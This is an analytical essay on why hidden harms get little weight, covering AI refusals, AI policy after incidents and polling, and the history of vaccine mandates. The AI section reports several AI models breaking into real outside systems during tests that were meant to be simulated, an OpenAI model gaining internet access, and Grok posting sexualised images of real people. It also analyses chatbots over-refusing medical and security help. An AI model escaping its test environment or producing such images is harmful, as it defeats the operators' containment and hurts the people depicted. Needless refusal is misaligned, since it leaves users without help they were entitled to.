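When a chatbot refuses to answer, the user notices the annoyance immediately, but other harm is harder to see. If someone asks about a worrying test result, gets a refusal and sees a doctor three weeks too late, neither the doctor nor the company is likely to connect the delay with the refusal. If the chatbot instead recommends a fatal dose of a drug, the conversation is evidence in a lawsuit.

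Security work has the same imbalance. If a model refuses to help a small company check its software and a criminal finds the flaw a month later, investigators will blame the criminal and perhaps the company. But if the model had written the criminal's attack program, the model developer's logs could show it. The refusal Hugging Face met while responding to a break-in became known only because the company was already investigating the attack and discussed it publicly.

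The general rule is that the harm people can trace to a decision-maker gets the most weight, even when it is the smaller harm:

harm that counts against the decision-maker = harm done × chance that somebody traces it to the decision

Suppose a strict setting for medical questions leads to serious harm for ten people a year who don't get the help they need, while a looser setting would harm two through dangerous answers. If people trace 1% of the harm from refusals and 80% of the harm from answers to its cause, the manager who chooses the setting can expect blame for 0.1 cases a year with the strict setting and 1.6 with the looser one. A manager who cares only about blame will choose the strict setting, even though it harms five times as many people.

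The same rule can make safeguards too weak against harm that is hard to trace, such as fraudulent emails, because the manager will hear more complaints for blocking requests to write them than for allowing those requests. We should therefore expect companies to be most cautious about disasters that might be traced to them, such as a biological attack, and less cautious about widespread fraud.

AI companies differ from drug regulators in ways that weaken the bias towards caution. They make money when they allow more, while a regulator doesn't profit from approving a drug. A blocked user can often get help from a fallback or a competitor within seconds, whereas a patient usually can't get an unapproved drug. Anthropic said it chose its near-total block on biology in June to avoid delaying the whole model, which is a commercial reason as much as a cautious one.

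Companies could learn more about the harm their refusals do by asking a sample of blocked users a few weeks later whether they got help elsewhere and, if not, what happened. Some users would exaggerate and others wouldn't answer, but companies would have some evidence about people who now appear in their records only as blocked requests.

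## How support for AI rules moved before and after visible incidents

Public health officials have long complained that governments pay for prevention only when they are frightened. Money and promises come during an outbreak and stop once it ends. Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, called this the "cycle of panic and neglect" in the bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017). By then only 37 countries had completed an international assessment of their readiness for outbreaks, and only two of those had used the results to draw up a plan with cost estimates. The poorer countries that had estimated the cost needed about $1 per person a year, so expense doesn't fully explain the neglect.

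American AI policy has followed a similar path. The government took on new duties in 2023, dropped many of them in 2025 and came under pressure to act again in 2026. But most of the public wanted rules even in the quiet period, and some of the alarm in 2026 came from warnings rather than actual harm.

### When an event changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a neglected problem in front of officials. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or group, or reveal that such harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether one will change anything.

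According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues, 2021), an event has more influence if it is severe or sudden. Suddenness helps partly because officials can blame chance instead of their own mistakes. An event's influence also depends on how people frame the problem and which agencies and laws already deal with it. Opportunities for change seldom come until several events have revealed the same problem, and they last only while the public and the press are still following the disaster and the recovery.

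The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get at least as much attention but don't often change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested issues, each side responds to the attention by flooding the debate with its own account of the problem. They also warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone has learned from the event, since many such laws just add money to existing programmes.

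An event can also cause an overreaction whose harms are hard to see. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 killed few people, if any, through radiation, but by May 2012 none of Japan's reactors was producing electricity. Power prices rose, so households used less heating. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that the resulting exposure to cold may have killed as many as 4,500 people.

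It can be reasonable for concern to rise after a disaster and fall in the years that follow. A disaster is evidence that the danger is greater than people thought, and years without another are weaker evidence that it is smaller. But with AI, safeguards may be the reason those years passed without a disaster.

### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

The first burst of government activity on AI came without a disaster to prompt it. ChatGPT had become a huge success, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

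In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Bustamante. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it selected models by size and cost, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science."

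Newsom explicitly rejected waiting for harm before acting, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He wanted an analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing, which researchers can produce without a disaster. Still, he had just signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks", including sexual deepfakes. The laws enacted that month addressed harms that already had victims, but not those that were only predicted.

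The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that developers of extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He added that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary commitments.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their platform six months earlier, arguing that the order hindered innovation, so the decision was partisan and not just a sign of fading alarm. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June, the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Newsom had cited the institute's work in the veto.

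In May 2025 the administration's allies in the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of these measures mainly argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies and that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and neither argument depends on whether AI had done any harm.

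In August 2025, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" because no company's model had improved itself so fast that it left all the others behind. Hardly anybody thought that safeguards had prevented such a takeoff, so his argument isn't a good example of the preparedness paradox. He was pointing to a prediction that had not come true, which is fair to hold against the people who made it if they gave a date.

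California passed a weaker law without waiting for a disaster. In June 2025, a group of experts Newsom had convened reported growing evidence of danger from AI, including help with biological weapons. He signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed the stronger bill.

The public's attitude doesn't seem to have shifted with Washington's. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

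### Grok's sexualised images

In the last days of 2025, many users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics found that 53% of the images it examined showed people in "minimal attire". About four in five of those people appeared to be women.

This harm was easier to trace than most AI harms. Grok's own account had posted the pictures, so nobody had to work out which AI model was responsible. Victims could recognise themselves, and anybody could see what kind of safeguard was missing.

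Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on January 12 and reported three days later that X had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images. But the measures reportedly covered Grok's public posts and not the separate Grok assistant on X, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On the morning of January 15, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear.

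The government also moved quickly, partly because it had a law ready. Sandle and Tabahriti (2026) reported in *UK investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok deepfake concerns* that a new offence of creating sexual deepfakes would come into force that week. Parliament had approved the offence in 2025, but ministers had not yet brought it into effect. Mediaweek's *UK launches investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI* quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promising to ban "nudification" apps through a bill already before Parliament.

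Enforcement took much longer. In September Ofcom warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. By mid-October the regulator was still deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cites Reuters' finding that Grok kept producing sexualised images even after users told it the subjects had not consented.

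The new restrictions probably met little resistance because very few people have a legitimate reason to digitally undress a stranger in a photograph. Biology classifiers, by contrast, get in the way of students and doctors.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June, and that the company had banned the account without telling the police. According to Lethbridge News Now, OpenAI said it had seen no credible or imminent planning, so the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them.

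Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, according to Global News. After the meeting, he said there had been "of course a failure", as Taylor (2026) reported in *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*.

The automated detection had worked, but the public learned about it only because the attack happened anyway. If OpenAI had alerted the police and they had prevented the shooting, nobody could have proved that the alert saved eight lives. The story might instead have been about an AI company that reported a teenager to the police over a chatbot conversation.

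Real attackers are so rare that if OpenAI had reported everyone its systems flagged for violence, nearly all of them would probably have been novelists, gamers or people who were merely angry. A cybersecurity law expert told Lethbridge News Now that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable". CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, blamed Parliament for the deeper failure of never setting out what AI companies must do when their systems detect potentially dangerous behaviour.

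In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes a duty for chatbot companies to act "responsibly", protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, and a new regulator that would take about 18 months to set up. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

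Another case besides the shooting added to the pressure for a law. The same month, Kristie Carrier, a New Brunswick mother, sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide and included screenshots of the daughter's conversations with ChatGPT. No court has ruled on the allegations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety organisation in Canada, told The Canadian Press that such lawsuits put pressure on lawmakers as well as companies. This fits the finding that several events have more effect than a single event.

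New information can also renew attention to a past event. In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, and Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether Carney meant the existing bill or a new one.

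### AI models that broke into real systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their own models.

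These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition. They were surprising and revealed a possible future danger, but the news came out piecemeal over several weeks, and no town or group of people stood out as the victims. Outsiders also depended heavily on the companies to tell them what had happened.

The clearest response came from a developer, not a legislature. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of its research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Like the limits on Grok, this change causes ordinary users almost no inconvenience. It controls what a model does during training, so it isn't evidence of whether people would accept more inconvenience to stop misuse by other users.

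### Alarm without a disaster

Public concern rose sharply in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

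This fits poorly with the idea that people support prevention only after they have seen harm. The resignation hurt nobody and did not make the feared catastrophe any more visible. But it was itself a visible event, in which a named person gave up a job and made a claim that anyone could understand. The 2023 warning had also moved officials without a disaster, so insiders' fears about AI seem able to have some of the same effect as an accident.

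Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracked the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That share rose only four points, from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, a period that included the Grok scandal, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the June export-control order. It then jumped to 16% in September and 21% in early October.

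The resignation can't explain all of those ten points, because the last of Anthropic's four disclosures also came in September and an election campaign was under way. Several events in quick succession may have mattered more than any one of them.

### What the polls asked

In polls from the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but the size of the majority depended on the question. The polls include a University of Southern California survey (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026), an AP-NORC Center poll (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026) and a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026).

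| Source | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | 2,980 Americans, October | How much the government does to regulate AI | 76% too little |
| MediaPost | Voters, published October 2 | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% in favour |
| Navigator Research | Americans, early October | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
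| Labow | 2,140 adults, September 24–28 | The pace of AI development | 64% too quick, 8% too slow |

Navigator's result is the most useful for measuring change because it has an earlier figure to compare with. Support for more regulation rose by six points from December 2025, while the share who considered AI a top issue tripled. Most people who wanted rules in October had probably wanted them all along, and how much they cared changed more than their opinion. This matters because politicians can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues. Even in October, far fewer people chose AI as a top issue than chose inflation and the cost of living (61%).

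Comparing polls from different pollsters can make opinion appear to shift when it hasn't. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 16 that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC put the figure at 64%, but it surveyed adults instead of voters, and small differences in wording could also account for much of the gap.

Party explains less of this than it does on many issues. In the USC survey, 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little. Navigator leans towards the Democrats, but Rasmussen Reports, which has a reputation for leaning towards the Republicans, also found in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation.

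It is harder to judge which party the public favours on AI. Rasmussen found a significant advantage for the Democrats, but in the AP-NORC poll 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters thought both the Trump administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

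### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but the election wasn't a vote on AI safeguards. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, an AI policy publication, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local contests. Groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well, which might make politicians less afraid of supporting such rules. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

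The clearest voting results on AI concerned data centres, the buildings that house the computers it runs on. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and pollution. People can see a data centre from the road and may see its effects on a monthly bill, so these results are weak evidence of whether voters would reward a politician for preventing a cyberattack.

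### Wanting rules and putting up with them

None of these questions covered what people would tolerate in their own use of AI. Someone can want the government to regulate AI companies and still be angry when Claude refuses to explain a lab result.

Heavy use of AI doesn't seem to turn many people against rules, even though frequent users have more chances to run into a safeguard. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report that 73% of daily users thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 76% of people who never used it. In Navigator Research's poll, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they loved the technology. But most daily users rarely ask about viruses or software exploits, and the polls don't report separate results for the few who are blocked often.

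"Regulation" also means different things to different people. When Navigator Research asked respondents for their top two concerns, 44% chose safety and security, which included cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons. The economy and effects on society each got 35%. Someone who wants the government to protect jobs would count as a supporter of regulation in these polls, even with no opinion about classifiers or identity checks.

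Support probably also depends on who writes the rules. When Navigator asked respondents to choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts and 21% picked AI companies. Most of the safeguards that annoyed users in 2026 were the companies' own, so a person could object to them and still sincerely support stricter rules from someone else.

A better poll would ask people about burdens they would bear themselves. It could ask whether they would accept having one in every hundred of their harmless questions refused, or hand over a copy of their passport, to make a biological attack less likely. It could also vary the number of refusals at random between respondents to find how many people would tolerate. A company could then ask the same question of users whose harmless requests it had just blocked.

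## What the history of vaccine mandates shows

The public has argued about AI safeguards for only a few years, which is too short to show what happens when a safeguard works for decades. Vaccination has a much longer record. Governments have made it compulsory, relaxed the rules and sometimes stopped it altogether, and these changes have occasionally let researchers see how much disease a vaccine had been preventing.

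### How a vaccine can lose support by working

Chen and Orenstein (1996), in *Epidemiologic Methods in Immunization Programs*, describe a shifting balance between the amount of disease, the share of people who get the vaccine, and the number who fall ill after getting it. The World Health Organization later published a version in five phases, which *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Anaphylaxis* summarises:

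1. Before there is a vaccine, the disease is common and nobody has side effects.
2. The vaccine spreads and the disease declines, while reports of side effects increase.
3. The disease becomes so rare that people worry more about the side effects. They lose confidence and uptake falls.
4. The disease returns, confidence recovers and uptake rises again.
5. If vaccination eradicates the disease, people can stop vaccinating.

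Suppose a disease killed 1,000 children a year before a vaccine cut the deaths to five, and the vaccine seriously harms ten children each year. Parents will hear of twice as many vaccine injuries as deaths from the disease, although the vaccine saves 995 lives a year. They will also hear of illnesses that the vaccine didn't cause. Babies get several vaccines at an age when some forms of epilepsy first appear, so a few will, by chance, have their first seizure soon after an injection.

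A successful vaccine can look as if it is failing. Chen and Orenstein point out that as more people get vaccinated, vaccinated people make up a larger share of the remaining cases. If a vaccine prevents 97% of cases and everyone is equally exposed, vaccinated people will make up about 3% of cases when half the population is vaccinated and about 75% when 99% is.

Burundi began vaccinating against measles in 1982. A large outbreak in 1988 raised doubts about the programme, even though it had halved measles illness and deaths. The programme's early success had let the number of unprotected people grow until there were enough for a big epidemic.

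### Compulsory smallpox vaccination in England

Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853, with a fine of up to £1 for parents who refused. An 1867 law let officials prosecute the same parents repeatedly, and from 1871 every district had to employ a vaccination officer. Parents who didn't pay their fines could lose their furniture or go to prison.

Opposition to compulsory smallpox vaccination grew quickly in the 1870s, just after an epidemic had killed more than 40,000 people. This doesn't fit the cycle, which would lead us to expect resistance after the disease had become rare. The epidemic killed hundreds in Leicester even though the town had vaccinated most of its children, and many residents concluded that vaccination didn't work. In 1885, tens of thousands of people demonstrated in the town against compulsory vaccination. Opponents then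 won control of the local board responsible for prosecutions and ended them.

Leicester relied instead on finding cases quickly, isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. Few parents there still had their babies vaccinated, but an outbreak in the early 1890s killed only about twenty people. Leicester still got some protection from vaccination, because its hospital staff and many people in neighbouring towns were vaccinated. Even so, vaccination's opponents had found a useful method. The campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s also tracked down cases, and then vaccinated the people around them.

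The objectors were also right about some side effects. Vaccinators often took material from one child's arm to vaccinate the next, which occasionally spread syphilis.

In 1898 Parliament ended repeated penalties for refusing vaccination and exempted parents who could convince magistrates that they sincerely believed it would harm their child. Magistrates granted more than 200,000 exemptions within months, yet vaccination rose from about 60% of newborns in 1898 to about 75% in 1905. The same law introduced a safer vaccine and sent vaccinators to people's homes, which probably also helped, as did a smallpox outbreak in London in 1901. Uptake fell again after 1907, when parents could get an exemption just by signing a declaration. An exemption that takes some effort may satisfy committed objectors without attracting parents who only want to avoid a trip to the doctor.

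### The whooping cough scare of the 1970s

The British whooping cough scare fits the cycle much better, because the disease had already become rare. In 1974 doctors at a London children's hospital described 36 children who had developed seizures or other neurological problems after whooping cough vaccination. The press took up the story, and some doctors questioned the vaccine. Uptake fell from about 80% to about 30% within a few years. Doctors reported about 2,000 cases in 1972 and more than 65,000 in 1978, and a second epidemic of similar size followed in 1982.

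The 1974 report couldn't establish that the vaccine had caused the illnesses, because it had no comparison group. A large British study later put the risk of lasting brain damage at about 1 in 310,000 injections, but in 1988 a High Court judge found that the evidence didn't establish even that small risk. In 2006 geneticists found mutations linked to a severe childhood epilepsy in 11 of 14 patients whose brain disorders doctors had blamed on the vaccine. However, the vaccine did often cause fever and pain.

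Uptake did not return to 80% until about 1990, more than ten years after the first epidemic. By then the government had run publicity campaigns and started paying family doctors for meeting vaccination targets. Fear of the disease may have helped, but it was not enough for a quick recovery.

Japan had a similar experience. According to *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*, publicity about alleged side effects led the country to stop vaccinating infants against whooping cough in 1975. Cases rose from about 400 in 1974 to more than 13,000 in 1979, when 41 people died. Japan resumed vaccination in 1981 with a new acellular vaccine, which contains only parts of the bacterium, according to *The relationship between mucosal immunity, nasopharyngeal carriage, asymptomatic transmission and the resurgence*. *Evaluation of Whole-Cell and Acellular Pertussis Vaccines* notes that acellular vaccines cause fewer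 reactions and made parents in many countries more willing to vaccinate.

In 1998 the epidemiologist Eugene Gangarosa and colleagues found that whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in countries that had kept vaccination coverage high through the 1970s, such as Hungary and Poland, than in countries where opposition had disrupted vaccination. Differences in how countries count cases are probably too small to explain such a large gap.

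Whooping cough can also return when confidence in vaccines hasn't fallen. *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Introduction of the Acellular Pertussis Vaccine* shows cases rising in the United States since the 1990s, although about 90–95% of children had their first three injections. Protection from the acellular vaccine fades sooner than protection from the older vaccine, so the switch reassured parents but may also have brought back some of the disease.

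### Measles and school mandates in the United States

Measles has returned to the United States on a scale not seen since the early 1990s. Parkinson (2026), in *Measles Update*, reports 6,943 confirmed cases in 2026 by December 3, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lists 12 deaths this year, while state health departments count at least 15. About 96% of patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. On November 17, the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

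The share of American kindergartners with both doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26. The share without both doses therefore rose from 4.8% to 7.6%, an increase of nearly 60%. A community generally needs more than 95% coverage to stop measles spreading. Georgetown CCF's *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) reports that only 11 states still met that level.

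Every state requires some vaccines for school but allows exemptions. The share of kindergartners with an exemption rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in a year, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026). Georgetown CCF found that medical exemptions had not increased since 2019–20, so the whole rise since then came from religious and personal objections. But about 280,000 kindergartners had no record of a complete MMR course, and only about 155,000 had an exemption from any vaccine, so at least 125,000 had neither a complete MMR record nor an exemption. Some may have missed appointments or lost paperwork.

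The invisibility of measles doesn't explain the timing of this decline very well. Measles had been rare for about two decades by 2019–20, when coverage was still above 95%. Coverage fell after the COVID-19 pandemic, and exemptions kept rising in 2025 even as measles became much more visible. Coverage figures lag behind opinion, because most children starting school in 2025 were due their first dose around 2021. Exemptions should lag less, because parents typically claim them when a child starts school.

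Florida's leaders made the most ambitious attempt to end school vaccine requirements in September 2025, when Governor Ron DeSantis and the state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced that they would work to remove all of them. KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* describes how even a weaker bill, which would have added an exemption for personal conscience, failed in the legislature. At a special session in April 2026, Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, refused to bring the issue to a vote. He was worried about children going to school without vaccines "that have been working for decades". He was crediting the vaccines with preventing disease, which people tend not to do, according to the preparedness paradox.

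Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said he remained committed to the vaccine plan as measles cases rose, according to WUSF's *DeSantis’ resolve to pass vaccine plan strengthens as measles cases rise* (2026). His health department then proposed dropping four vaccine requirements that it could change without the legislature: chickenpox, hepatitis B, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. The department couldn't drop the requirements for seven other diseases, including measles and polio, because they are set in state law, according to NOTUS's *Florida Prepares to Roll Back School Vaccine Requirements*.

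Family doctors and others challenged the proposal, arguing that the department had not followed proper procedures. The rule can't take effect during the dispute (WLRN, *Did school vaccines just become a campaign issue in Florida?*, 2026), so Florida's requirements remain in force for now. The hearing runs from December 14 to 18 (WUSF, *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18*, 2026). DeSantis could still get the change through before he leaves office on January 5 (Sexton, *‘Ambitious’ timeline means DeSantis could pass new vax rules*, 2026).

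In a 2025 poll by KFF and The Washington Post, 81% of parents supported school vaccine requirements. The New York Times' *In Florida’s Panhandle a Hearing on School Vaccine Mandates Gets Heated* (2025) cites a University of North Florida survey in which nearly two-thirds of respondents opposed ending the mandates. People can evidently support a safeguard long after they last saw the harm it prevents. But measles can spread when only 8% of children are unprotected, so support from a large majority isn't enough to prevent outbreaks.

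### Whether outbreaks bring people back

The last part of the cycle depends on fear of the disease. During New Mexico's 99-case measles outbreak in 2025, uptake of the MMR vaccine rose by 55%, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year’s outbreak* (2026). Some of that increase may have come from people who already supported vaccination and had fallen behind or wanted their children protected earlier. An official campaign was also under way, so the figure doesn't isolate the outbreak's effect.

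Other studies have found smaller effects. In 2018 the economist Emily Oster reported that a large whooping cough outbreak in an American county reduced the share of unvaccinated children entering kindergarten by 28%. Few children were unvaccinated to begin with, so the share fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

The paediatrician Elizabeth Wolf and colleagues found an even smaller increase in vaccination during Washington State's whooping cough epidemic of 2012. The share of infants who were up to date with their vaccinations rose from about 67% to about 70%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The study ruled out a surge in vaccination, though not an effect as large as Oster's.

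Researchers have tried to make disease visible without waiting for an outbreak. In 2014, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested four messages on 1,759 American parents, including photographs of sick children and a mother's account of her son's measles. None made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child, and the mother's story increased belief in serious side effects. But in a 2015 experiment on 315 adults by the psychologist Zachary Horne and colleagues, similar material about the danger of disease made attitudes to vaccines more favourable. That experiment measured general attitudes, which may be easier to change than a parent's decision.

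Outbreaks may have more influence on legislators, though not always in the same direction. After a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in late 2014, California abolished non-medical exemptions. In 2025, Texas had more than half of the country's measles cases but passed a law making exemptions easier to get, according to Dayton Daily News' *National childhood vaccination rates fall again as exemptions set another record*.

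### Whether compulsion helps or backfires

School mandates probably raise uptake. Chen and Orenstein report that in the mid-1970s, American states without school vaccination laws had 1.7 to 2.0 times as much measles as states with them. The states may have differed in other ways, but California provides a before-and-after comparison. Sindiso Nyathi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the state's stricter law had raised MMR coverage by about 3 percentage points. Medical exemptions also rose slightly, which suggests that a few parents found a doctor to exempt their children. Italy made more childhood vaccines compulsory in 2017, and its measles vaccine coverage among two-year-olds rose from about 87% in 2016 to about 94% in 2019.

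Some evidence suggests that mandates can also cause a backlash. In a 2016 experiment by the psychologists Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm, participants made decisions about two imaginary vaccines. When the first was compulsory, people who disliked vaccination became angrier and were 39% less likely to choose the second. In real life, a mandate for one vaccine could therefore reduce uptake of others.

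COVID-19 brought larger tests of mandates, with mixed results. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer found that requiring proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter places such as restaurants increased uptake in France and Italy but not in Germany or Denmark. In the United States, Stephen Rains and Adam Richards compared states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination for some people with states that banned such requirements. They found that the mandates didn't raise COVID-19 vaccination, and that states with mandates later had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than expected. Political differences between states make the comparison difficult, but the finding is a reason to count a mandate's effects on other vaccines before calling the mandate a success.

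Vaccine mandates seem most useful for people who have no strong objection and just need a reason to get around to it. They also worked better for familiar childhood vaccines than for a new, politically disputed one.

### Distrust, ideology and real side effects

Many experts blame the invisibility of the diseases that vaccines prevent. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, attribute public complacency to the success of earlier vaccination. *Vaccine confidence* reports that parents' refusals of some vaccines almost doubled between 2006 and 2013. But measles was already rare in 2006, so its disappearance alone can't explain why refusals rose over the next seven years. Perhaps invisibility makes people easier to persuade that a vaccine is unnecessary, but something else determines when they are persuaded.

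Distrust is one possible explanation for the loss of support. *Sustaining Vaccine Confidence in the 21st Century* lists suspicion of drug companies, researchers and governments among the reasons people refuse vaccines. Most primary care doctors interviewed for *Building on Vaccine Confidence in the Aftermath of the Pandemic* said that patients' doubts about COVID-19 vaccines had spread to other vaccines, including childhood ones. This explanation fits the timing in the United States better than the invisibility of the diseases does, although doctors' impressions can't show how many patients changed their minds.

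Ideology also matters. Ladapo compared mandates to slavery and questioned a government's right to tell people what to put in their bodies. Someone who objects for that reason could accept every estimate of lives saved and still oppose mandates.

Some people reject vaccines because vaccines have hurt people. In 1955 American children received polio vaccine containing live virus that the manufacturer had failed to inactivate. According to *Vaccine confidence in China after the Changsheng vaccine incident*, about 200 developed paralytic polio and 10 died. The United States responded with stricter standards and a system for monitoring side effects. Chen and Orenstein describe how government advisers recommended stopping smallpox vaccination when it had become riskier for Americans than smallpox itself. Sceptics were right to ask whether the protection was still worth its side effects.

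These explanations call for different remedies. Evidence that vaccines prevented disease could reduce complacency, but it won't satisfy someone who objects to compulsion, and a person who distrusts the government may not believe its estimate. If a batch of vaccine is dangerous, the remedy is to fix the problem rather than improve the publicity.

### Estimating the deaths that vaccines prevented

*Estimated number of reported vaccine-preventable disease cases averted* compares cases in Sweden after vaccination began with rates from before, and concludes that vaccination averted more than 1.5 million reported cases of measles, mumps, whooping cough and polio. There is a partial check on these estimates, because Sweden stopped routine whooping cough vaccination in 1979 and didn't resume until the mid-1990s. Reported whooping cough cases climbed to 140 per 100,000 people in 1991, compared with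 a median of 7.6 in the years with vaccination.

For a new disease such as COVID-19, researchers can't use decades of earlier records. A simple method multiplies four numbers for each age group:

deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the disease × share of those who would have died × share of those deaths the vaccine prevents

Suppose 100 million people get a vaccine. One team assumes that 60% would have been infected, that 0.5% of infections would have been fatal, and that the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths. It estimates that the vaccine averted 270,000 deaths. Another team assumes 20%, 0.25% and 75%, and gets 37,500. The estimates differ by a factor of about seven, even though no single assumption differs by more than a factor of three.

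The two best-known global estimates for COVID-19, published by Oliver Watson and colleagues in 2022 and John Ioannidis and colleagues in 2025, differ even more.

| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | 2020 to 2024 |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 million or 19.8 million | 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4.0 million) |
| Method | Simulated epidemics in 185 countries and territories | Multiplied rates for each age group |
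| Protection of people other than the vaccinated | Included | Left out |

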